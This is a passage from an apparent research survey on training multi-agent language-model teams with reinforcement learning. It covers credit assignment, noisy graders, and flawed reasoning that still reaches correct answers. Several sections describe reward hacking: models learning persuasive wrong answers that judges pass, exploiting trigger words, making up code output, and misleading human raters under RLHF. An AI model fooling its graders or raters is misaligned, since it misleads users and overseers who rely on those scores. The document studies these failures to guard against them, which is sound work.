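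Chen and colleagues prove that deleting an agent measures something other than the value of its message. Suppose a checker that receives no draft writes its own answer and succeeds 30% of the time. Deletion credits a flawed draft with 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 on average and a sound one with 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6, while their true advantages are −0.2 and +0.2. Both figures are 0.4 too high, and 0.4 is the value of having a writer at all. The error arises because the checker now reads something it would never see in a normal run. More runs can't reduce it. Its size is at most

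(range of values of what later agents might read) × (distance between what they read with and without the agent)

where the distance is the largest possible difference in the probability of any event.

Deletion can still be a sound basis for training. The error is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank. Subtracting the solo result also leaves the average update unchanged, as does subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The error matters when someone compares credit between agents or takes a positive number to mean that a message was good.

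Chen and colleagues measured the error at 150 decisions in their three-agent team. At 52 of these, the Reasoner's message had the most influence and its alternatives differed in value. The error at those 52 averaged only +0.02, but the middle half of the errors ranged from −0.08 to +0.19.

CCPO's results are modest. On MATH500, it beat shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points with four models. On AMC23, another competition test, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 25% to 35% but lowered Qwen2.5 7B from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, one model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than shared reward because it also scored the solo answers.

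The same paper reports that MATH500 scores fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in three models when the Thinker was absent after training. The drop was far smaller than in the writer example, but the Solver, unlike the writer, had practiced answering alone.

### Estimating credit from finished runs

COSAC needs no extra scoring. Deshmukh and colleagues fit a simple formula to a batch of finished runs. In this formula, the team's reward is the sum of separate values for each agent's action. The agents then generate imaginary continuations, and the formula scores them.

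The formula happens to fit the writer and checker perfectly. A sound draft is worth 0.9, a flawed draft 0, a repair 1 and leaving the draft alone 0. The credit for a flawed draft has a direct part, from the draft itself, and an indirect part, from its effect on the checker:

direct: 0 − 0.45 = −0.45

indirect: 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25

The indirect part comes from the checker repairing half of the flawed drafts but only a quarter of all drafts. The total is −0.2 even in a run where the checker repaired the draft, because COSAC averages over the actions the checker might have taken.

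A plain sum fails when actions matter only in combination. Deshmukh and colleagues show this with a game that gives two agents +1 if their numbers are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. Agents learned more slowly with COSAC than with shared reward, but faster once COSAC included terms for pairs of actions. The number of these terms grows quickly in larger teams. COSAC also has difficulty with free-form text, because it has to sort messages into groups before it can fit the formula, and it can't distinguish between good and bad messages in the same group.

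Deshmukh and colleagues measured regret, which is one minus the average reward during training. On ten science questions, where agents were rewarded for agreeing on the right answer, COSAC reduced regret by 17% compared with the best alternative. On ten programming tasks, it reduced regret by 61% compared with shared reward, but one task accounted for most of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and the final rewards were equal in 22 of 30 comparisons. COSAC therefore seems to speed up learning more than it improves the team's final performance.

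| Method | What it compares | Extra cost | Result compared with shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | A message with others the agent could have written | Reruns of the later agents, each with a score | +8.28 points on MATH500 with short answers |
| CCPO | The team with the team minus one agent | Solo answers and their scores | +1.0 to +2.2 points on MATH500, mixed elsewhere |
| COSAC | An action with the agent's average action, using a fitted formula | Imaginary continuations, no new scores | 17% less regret on science questions, 61% less on programming |

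C3 did badly in Deshmukh and colleagues' own comparison. In an artificial game with ten agents and a fixed number of reward evaluations, its regret was 0.273, compared with 0.125 for shared reward and 0.102 for COSAC. C3 assigned credit much more accurately than shared reward did, but every rerun used an evaluation, so it made fewer updates. Chen and colleagues' mathematics problems suit C3 because checking an answer takes almost no computation and writing one takes a lot. C3 would be a poor choice if each score required a laboratory test or an expert's time.

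### Which agent caused the failure?

When the checker misses a flaw and the team fails, shared reward gives each agent −0.7. Splitting this according to how much each step changed the chance of success gives the writer −0.2 and the checker −0.5. The writer made the first mistake, but the chance of success fell most when the checker approved the draft. Either mistake could reasonably count as the point where the run went wrong.

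The checker gets more blame only because it usually catches half of the flaws. If it never caught any, a flawed draft would be worth 0 and the team's average would be 0.45, so the writer would get −0.45 and the checker 0. A checker that never catches flaws therefore gets no blame, like the opponent who never takes an undefended queen. C3 has the same weakness because it takes its alternatives from the agent's current policy. To hold the checker responsible, a trainer needs an outside standard, such as what a competent checker would have done with the same draft.

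Chen and colleagues describe two proposals for assigning blame in teams. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) would remove an agent from some point in the record onwards, calculate its Shapley share, and use a judge's scores to divide that share among its messages. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) reruns the team's work with one message removed. The writer's case shows why a wrong message might be useful. If a checker succeeds 30% of the time with no draft and 50% of the time with a flawed one, deleting the flawed draft makes failure more likely.

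The agents can also judge each other. SEPO, a companion method to CCPO, starts from +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then adjusts each agent's reward slightly based on its own and its partner's ratings of its contribution. After a wrong answer, the agent with the higher rating gets the larger penalty. In tests with two models and one mixed pair, SEPO did better than shared reward on some benchmarks and worse on others.

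A method of assigning blame should be tested against something other than its own estimates, because otherwise the test shows only that the method is consistent with them. Rerunning the work from a given step can provide an independent check in small teams, but the computation needed grows quickly as runs get longer. Zhang notes that researchers mostly train on runs of up to about a hundred steps, while Moonshot reports up to 1,500 steps for Kimi K2.5 and 4,000 for its successor. In a run that long, a single objection to a bad plan can decide the result. If 1,500 steps ran one after another, rerunning the rest of the work 16 times from every step would take about 12,000 times as long as the original run.

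## What happens when the mistake is the grader's?

A grader that makes random mistakes weakens the training signal, but correct answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones unless the grader is very bad. If an agent can cause the mistakes, training can teach it to fool the grader instead of answering correctly.

Suppose a grader passes correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and each pass earns a reward of 1. A policy that answers a share c of the questions correctly then has an expected reward of

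t × c + f × (1 − c) = f + (t − f) × c

The standalone f term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy does best. The strength of the signal is t − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader. When t − f is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when it is negative, training favors wrong answers.

*Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, an AICET project at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. The judges recognized over 96% of the correct feedback but caught under 25% of the incorrect feedback. At those limits, t is 0.96 and f is 0.75, so the signal, t − f, is 0.21, about a fifth of full strength.

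The table compares this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 14 judges, and three mathematics graders from other studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed.

| Grader | Correct answers passed (t) | Wrong answers passed (f) | Signal (t − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Language-model verifier, mathematics | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
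| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code feedback | 83.8% | 46.5% | 0.37 |
| The 14 judges at the stated limits, code feedback | 96% | 75% | 0.21 |

A judge can have high accuracy and still give a weak signal. If nine in ten pieces of feedback are correct, the judge in the last row is right 89% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 81%, although Gemini's signal is nearly twice as strong. A weak signal also requires more data. If a policy is right about half the time, a trainer using the judge in the last row needs about 11 times as many answers as one using a perfect grader to measure a given change in accuracy equally well.

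### Random mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random grading errors affect GRPO. On average, the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by

(t − f) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Their analysis predicts that noise slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as t − f is positive. When they deliberately corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose with a positive signal and fell with a negative one.

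The formula also shows why researchers disagree about which errors do more harm. Suppose a grader either passes 30% of wrong answers (false positives) or rejects 30% of correct ones (false negatives). The signal is 0.7 in both cases. If the model answers correctly 20% of the time, the difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers is 1.41 with the false positives and 2.02 with the false negatives, so the false positives slow learning more. If the model answers correctly 80% of the time, the two figures swap. Random mistakes therefore do more damage when they affect the more common kind of answer.

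This may be why Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful on a hard programming task, while *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives hurt small models faster on grade-school mathematics. The latter study also tested the prediction that enough computation makes up for noise, and found that letting the models write many more answers per question did not close the accuracy gap. Gupta and Joshi point out that the prediction assumes training without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Such a penalty is common, and with it the final accuracy depends on the noise.

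Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the trainers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a signal of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

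High scores under a noisy grader can also be misleading. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test reward of 0.892 when the grader's false positive and false negative rates were both 5%, and 0.851 when both were 40%. When both were 50%, the reward carried no information about correctness, yet the peak was still 0.781, so most of the score didn't depend on accurate grading.

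A wrong answer key is worse than random noise because it repeatedly rewards the same mistake. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training data from earlier work, supposedly all wrong, contained correct answers. After they removed the correct answers, models trained on the remaining data did 8–10% worse on mathematics tests than models trained on clean data. Gupta and Joshi explain that the wrong answers came from the model's own errors, so the key rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make.

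### Rewards from a coin toss

When a coin toss decides the reward, t equals f and the signal is zero. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report in *Spurious Rewards* that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. The dispute over memorized test problems and clipping concerns these experiments.

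Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that neither explanation is sufficient, because the result also depends on what the model can almost do already. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun adding more task-focused text. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6.

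The effect of random rewards also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. When they trained on these prompts with random rewards, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one run. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction may have prompted useful habits that some of the random updates then strengthened.

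The averages are better evidence than the best runs, because picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses information about correctness that the rewards did not contain. The average gains still show that a higher test score doesn't prove the grader was accurate. Gupta and Joshi recommend a comparison run with random rewards, which would show how much of the improvement depended on having a grader.

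### Mistakes that the agent can provoke

So far, t and f have been the same for every kind of answer. Suppose instead that an agent can write in two styles. Its plain answers are correct 80% of the time, and the grader passes 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its persuasive answers are correct only 50% of the time. The grader again passes 95% of the correct ones, but it also passes 80% of the wrong ones. The expected rewards are

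plain: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

persuasive: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875

Training will therefore favor the persuasive style, and more training will strengthen that preference, as it did for the trap that careless opponents fell into. The persuasive style earns more reward whenever it fools the grader more than 61% of the time.

The grader's average error rates would not reveal this. If the agent used both styles equally often, the grader would pass 95% of all correct answers and 60% of all wrong ones. The difference between those rates is a signal of 0.35, which looks safely positive.

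Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such mistakes by building them into an otherwise perfect grader for arithmetic problems. One version passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another passed any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with accurate grading reached 85.6%, compared with 64.3% for one trained with the "Certainly" grader and 0.6% for one trained with the "python" grader.

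The difference came from the behavior that accompanied each word. With "Certainly", the model mostly kept its normal reasoning and added the word at the start. With "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging the true advantage of answers containing a given phrase. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average usually made training level off early. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear.

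A grader that makes fewer errors can do more harm. When the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, progress stalled. When it accepted them on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives were less dangerous because a model earns more reward by avoiding them. For example, when one grader rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

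Ordinary graders have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that favored the opening phrases of reasoning. When its scores were used as the training reward, 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Some natural mistakes are harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined programming tests that let some wrong programs through. They report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and that the mistakes did not become more common over 800 steps. Perhaps the gaps differed so much between tasks that no single habit could exploit them.

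Testing a grader before training may also overstate its reliability. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers passed 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a stronger model's. A grader could therefore become less reliable as the policy improves during training.

### Corrupted reward channels

The theory of corrupted reward channels covers the general case, where the reward an agent observes can differ from the true reward in some situations. Gupta and Joshi cite its result that corruption in a few situations can make an agent fall short of the best policy by almost the largest possible amount.

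Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 situations. In 999 of them, the observed reward is correct and never more than 0.9. In the last one, the true reward is 0 but the observed reward is 1. The observed reward is wrong in only 0.1% of situations, but an agent that maximizes it will choose the corrupted one every time. If the agent chose at random among the 100 situations with the highest observed rewards, it would choose the corrupted one only 1% of the time, though it would earn less true reward on average than if it chose the best situation.

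### Misled human raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgments replace the checker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained this way on question answering and programming learned to persuade evaluators to accept even wrong answers.

For comparison, the study trained other models with accurate rewards, based on the right answers and the full set of program tests. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, these models got better at choosing answers but not at explaining them, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Rewards based on human approval can therefore fail to credit better answers, as well as credit wrong ones.

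Later research found similar problems with model judges. In medical training that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge marked answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. But in another study, a policy trained with judges that reasoned before deciding still produced answers that fooled the separate, supposedly more reliable judge used to check the results.

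### Do model judges share the human bias?

People let results influence their ratings of decisions even when they know the odds. The closest established test for language models concerns "fallacy oversight", which *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines as ignoring errors in reasoning and looking only at whether the final result is correct. In the paper's example, an answer correctly says that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, but wrongly explains that this is because 3.8 has fewer digits.

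Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test with newer judges. Each judge first compared two answers that reached the same correct result. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense, so the judge should have switched to the other one. Adjusted for random changes of verdict, the rate at which judges overlooked the nonsense was 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1% for GPT-4o, and 2% to 10% for five models from 2026.

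Recent judges therefore seem to notice most blatant errors. But these errors were very blatant. One rewritten solution used unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to work out the price of a pen, so the test is weak evidence of how judges handle a subtle mistake in a long proof. Both answers also reached the correct result, so the test doesn't directly measure outcome bias. A direct test would keep the decision and the odds the same and change only the result, as the bypass story did.

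The same study found that style still affects judges. Rewriting one answer in an emotional tone changed 29 to 38 verdicts per 100 among the 2026 models, mostly against the emotional answer. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so some of these changes may not reflect bias.

Hindsight bias requires a different test, because a judge who learns that something happened should become certain that it did. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) separates that certainty from a distorted estimate of how likely the event seemed beforehand. In one condition, a model estimates how likely an outcome is before being told whether it happened. In others, the model is told the outcome and estimates how likely it would have seemed from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to ignore what it was told. Another condition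 reveals the outcome and repeats the original question, to which the right answer is now 100%.

Jhang mainly tested whether asking a model for several weighted estimates improves its judgments. Only one of 45 planned tests found an effect larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth attention. In that test, gpt-oss-120b fell further short of 100% for outcomes it had just learned about, which is not hindsight bias.

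Other evidence suggests that some models have hindsight bias. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each one in at least some of the models. Jhang also cites Matsuura and colleagues, who found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models judged clinical timelines.

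Seeing the correct answer can make a judge less accurate. *AgentJudgeBench* tested six judges on 3,808 tasks in which agents had to call software tools in the right order. Seeing the correct answer reduced agreement with a programmed check by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges may have relied too heavily on that answer and marked down other valid solutions. But as the tasks became harder, agreement fell 1.5 times as fast without the answer as with it, so hiding it is not always better.

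### Which error does each remedy remove?

If a trainer knows t and f, the expected reward can be converted back into the share of correct answers:

c = (reward − f) / (t − f)

This corrects the size of the signal when mistakes are random, but it doesn't remove mistakes that depend on style. With the average rates of 0.95 and 0.60, the formula gives estimates of 51% correct for the plain style and 79% for the persuasive style, when the true figures are 80% and 50%. The trainer would have to measure the error rates separately for each style.

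Using several judges can reduce false positives, but a majority vote is the wrong rule when each judge is too lenient. Suppose 14 judges make independent mistakes, with error rates at the limits reported in the Singapore study. A majority vote would reject only about 1% of wrong answers. If four objections were enough to reject an answer, the panel would catch about 48% of the wrong ones and reject only about 0.2% of the correct ones. In AICET's tests, the largest error in estimating a model's quality was 2.8% with this rule and 14.8% with majority voting. But real judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes.

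Using an accurate grader at some training steps can limit the damage from grading mistakes that a model exploits. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step mostly fixed the early leveling-off, while preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty grader, but combined it with correct reasoning.

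The simplest remedy for outcome and hindsight bias is to have the judge rate the decision before seeing the result, provided the judge already knows the odds.

*RLHS* (2025) takes the opposite approach and gives raters more information about results. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows them simulated consequences of an assistant's advice before they rate it. For example, a customer who is told that a camera is waterproof might give the advice a lower rating after a simulated trip to the beach shows that it isn't. In tests on three kinds of consulting task and in experiments with people, this method produced more useful advice than ordinary RLHF, and users remained highly satisfied.

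The method targets mistakes caused by a good first impression. If seeing the consequences meant that 10% of wrong persuasive answers fooled the rater instead of 80%, the reward for the persuasive style would fall from 0.875 to 0.525, below the 0.78 for the plain style.

Showing raters simulated outcomes doesn't remove outcome bias, and showing only one could make it worse. If an assistant recommended the bypass operation, 8% of accurate simulations would end in the patient's death, and a rater who saw one of these might mark down good advice. Showing many simulations would reduce this effect of luck but would not correct a mistake in the simulator. If the simulated customers never take their cameras near water, the assistant can keep telling them that every camera is waterproof.

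## Do rewards for correct answers teach flawed reasoning?

Rewards for correct answers can teach flawed reasoning if a flawed method reaches the right answer more often than the model's other attempts do. Sound reasoning is usually right more often than flawed reasoning, so training tends to favor it. But a model that can recall or guess answers may get more reward from that shortcut than from sound reasoning.

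Even an answer check that never makes a mistake can't show how the model got the answer, and rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning written before it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this in *CARE* to explain what they call the "Right Answer, Wrong Reason" trap in medical models. Because the answer depends on the question as well as the reasoning, a model can get its answer straight from the question, and training will still reinforce reasoning that it wrote but didn't use.

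### How a bad solution reaches the right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based only on its final answers. They then looked for mathematics problems it had answered correctly through unsound reasoning, and sorted the flaws into six types.

| Flaw | Cases | Example |
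|---|---|---|
| Skipping a condition | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | 21 | Testing a rule on 1, 2 and 3, then declaring it true for every number |
| Miracle step | 21 | Suddenly writing x = 1003 after some confused steps |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be |
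| Harmless error | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the size of x |

Some of these errors are much worse than others. A student who forgets to check that x isn't zero may have nearly solved the problem, but cancelling the sixes involves no method at all.

Several errors can also cancel out. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the volume of a solid region. The model described the region as a flat square, calculated its area as 256 and multiplied by one eighth for no valid reason. This gave 32, the correct volume.

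In a miracle step, the model states the right expression without deriving it. One problem from Mang and colleagues asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed attempts, the model suddenly proposed the correct pair and tested it only for n = 1. It then made a calculation error while arguing that no other pair would work.

The model may have remembered the answer. To test this, Mang and colleagues had it answer without reasoning and collected 64 of its most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. In one of the tests, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different blind guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. But the model could have used clues in the question to narrow the range, and Mang and colleagues say their evidence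 for memorization is only a correlation.

### When the model guesses

Guessing works much better on multiple-choice questions. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AudioRSI*, trained a model on questions about sound recordings, with four options per question and eight sampled answers. They point out that a reward for the final answer gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound derivation. If all eight answers are blind guesses, the chance that at least one is right is

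1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90

So in nine groups out of ten, training reinforces at least one pure guess, along with whatever reasoning came before it.

These rewards don't make guessing more common, however. On average, two of the eight guesses are right, which gives a baseline of 0.25. Each right guess then gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so the adjusted rewards for guessing sum to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. The model does become more likely to choose the correct option for that question, which could help it memorize the answer if the question comes up again.

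If some of the attempts use a better method, guesses receive a negative reward on average. Suppose half the attempts are guesses, which succeed 25% of the time, and the other half use sound reasoning that succeeds 70% of the time. The average score is 0.475, which is subtracted from each attempt's score. A lucky guess gets +0.525, but guesses as a whole average 0.25 − 0.475 = −0.225, while sound reasoning averages +0.225.

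Admitting ignorance scores worse than guessing because it never earns anything. If the model guesses half the time and says that it doesn't know the other half, its average score is 0.125. Guesses score an average of 0.125 above that, and admissions score 0.125 below it. Training therefore teaches the model to guess, even when it knows nothing about the answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even when a question has no answer.

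A penalty for wrong answers can fix this. If a wrong answer loses a third of a point, a blind guess among four options has an expected score of 0.25 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0, the same as admitting ignorance. A model that can rule out two of the options would still expect to gain 0.33 by guessing, which is reasonable because it knows something. With a larger penalty, admitting ignorance is better than guessing blindly.

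### Why sound reasoning usually gains

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, extend the comparison between guessing and reasoning to flawed reasoning in general. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same chance for flawed reasoning. The average score is

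pα + (1 − p)β

Subtracting this from α and from β gives the average credit for each kind of reasoning:

sound: (1 − p) × (α − β)

flawed: −p × (α − β)

GRPO also divides both by the same positive number, which doesn't change their signs. Sound reasoning therefore gains on average whenever α is greater than β.

Rewarding correct answers can favor sound reasoning on average even when most correct answers come from flawed reasoning. If 20% of attempts are sound, and sound attempts succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 30%, the average score is 0.42 and 57% of correct answers come from flawed attempts. When the reward is the score minus this average, each correct answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −0.42. Flawed attempts fail often enough that their average reward is −0.12, compared with +0.48 for sound attempts.

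Zhou and colleagues prove that training makes a shortcut more probable when it leads to a correct answer. But their formula counts only the successes. When the trainer subtracts a baseline from the reward, training also makes the shortcut less probable each time it fails, so their proof doesn't show that shortcuts become more probable overall.

Wen and colleagues accept that flawed reasoning will sometimes succeed more often than sound reasoning, because a model's existing biases can happen to produce the right answer. Even when flawed attempts do worse as a group, they include many different methods, and one kind of shortcut may still do better than sound reasoning, as in this invented example.

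| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Success rate | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 40% | 70% | +0.19 |
| Confused reasoning | 40% | 10% | −0.41 |
| Recalled answer with made-up reasoning | 20% | 95% | +0.44 |

Sound reasoning succeeds 70% of the time and the two flawed kinds together only 38%, so Wen and colleagues' condition holds. Sound reasoning becomes more common at first, but recall grows faster. Once the confused attempts have disappeared, the average score is at least 0.78, which is above sound reasoning's 0.70, so sound reasoning starts to become less common. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but here it rises towards 95% because the flawed attempts that remain are the ones that usually succeed. Recall is useless on a question the model has never seen, so the risk of rewarding it is greatest when the trainer reuses familiar problems.

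### Does training make correct answers sounder?

Reasoning improved, but slowly, when Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. They used a smaller model to judge the reasoning behind each correct answer. The share with sound reasoning began to rise in the first few steps and kept rising on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, the trained model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

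They also compared another trained version of the same model with the original, allowing each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The original eventually caught up when only the answer had to be right, but when the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is better evidence because its problems appeared after the original model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on a set with many physics problems.

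These results depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each solution several times and compared three ways of combining the verdicts. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

Chen and colleagues found that the effect varies between problems. They studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time, and used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind its correct answers. On the problems that the model went on to learn, the reasoning improved substantially early in training. On many others, the model made no real progress despite occasional correct answers, and the reasoning behind those answers often remained poor. These problems made up 30% of the hard problems for the smallest model in the study and 17% to 22% for the two larger ones.

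A shortage of successes can't fully explain the gap, because it remained when Chen and colleagues made sure that every group contained one correct solution and seven wrong ones. They also found that the updates from correct solutions to these problems had little in common with the updates from other problems. Training on a solution that works by coincidence on one problem does little to help with others. After much longer training, the model solved some of these problems far more often but did worse on separate test problems, which suggests that it had memorized the problems it improved on.

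Other studies found that training often made reasoning less relevant to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles, and measured two things:

- Causal importance: they cut the reasoning short at each point, made the model answer immediately, and averaged how much the probability of its final answer changed.
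- Sufficiency: they checked whether another model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did from the reasoning and the question together.

Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. Both rose reliably only when accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

On many tasks, the model didn't need to reason. A model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first on tasks where both measures ended up low. Reasoning first raised accuracy by 18 points more on tasks where either measure ended up high.

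*CORA* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that work with images. Their final answers often differed from the answer their reasoning implied, and this mismatch often grew during training. When the two differed, the final answer was right more often than the reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) also found that this kind of training can leave models with accurate answers but incoherent reasoning.

| Study | Tasks | What it measured | Effect of training |
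|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Mathematics | Share of correct answers with sound reasoning | Rose slowly |
| Chen and colleagues | Hard mathematics | Quality of reasoning behind correct answers | Rose on some problems, stayed low on others |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 tasks, many of them puzzles | Whether the answer depended on the reasoning | Fell in 19 tasks |
| *CORA* | Questions about images | Whether the reasoning and the answer agreed | Agreement often fell |

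Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. If a model remembers an answer and then writes a perfect derivation of it, Wen and colleagues count this as sound reasoning, but Yu and colleagues would find that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. An answer can also depend heavily on wrong reasoning.

The tasks also differ in how much sound reasoning helps. It gives a model a large advantage on a competition problem with a thousand possible answers, which is hard to solve without reasoning, but no advantage on a puzzle that the model can learn to answer directly.

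The starting model also matters. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, when the model's reasoning on a task was sufficient before training, it tended to remain so afterward. On eight tasks where the reasoning had been poor, they first showed the model 64 explanations written by a stronger model, then trained it with the same reward for correct answers. Sufficiency rose to about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas without the explanations it fell below 0.1. This fits Wen and colleagues' argument, because a reward can reinforce sound reasoning only if the model sometimes produces it.

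Mang and colleagues' results are also consistent with Wen and colleagues'. Mang's team counted flaws after training but didn't compare them with the original model's, so their results show that flawed reasoning survives this kind of training, not that training makes it more common. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, their model found a correct answer with sound reasoning for only 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. Also rewarding the quality of the reasoning raised this to 62.6%.

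Stronger models also reach correct answers through bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 32 problems. GPT-5 had flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates, from 14% to 48%, are probably much higher than they would be on a normal set of problems, because the researchers chose problems for which every correct answer from their small model had flawed reasoning.

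### Learning to find errors from verdicts alone

A reward for a correct final judgment can also teach a model to check individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) describes models trained to judge other models' solutions. The judge thinks in writing, labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid, then decides whether the whole solution is correct. Only this final verdict affects its reward.

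One example shows why checking steps helps. A solution gives the value of 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, based on the rule that any positive integer raised to the power of 0 is 1. The judge detects that the solution has confused the base with the exponent, so it rejects the answer. A judge that misses the mistake is more likely to give the wrong verdict and receive no reward.

After training on only about 3,200 solutions, the judges became much better at finding the first error. On ProcessBench, a test that also includes solutions without errors, one version of Qwen3-4B improved from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100, and another, designed to think longer, improved from 60.3 to 85.2.

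Writing out its reasoning seems to be essential to the judge's improvement. Its score rose by 13.9 points when it could reason first, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels immediately. The judge may already have been able to recognize many of these errors. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that rewards for correct answers change what models write rather than how they internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning.

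Fan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the judge's thoughts reveal about which steps are valid:

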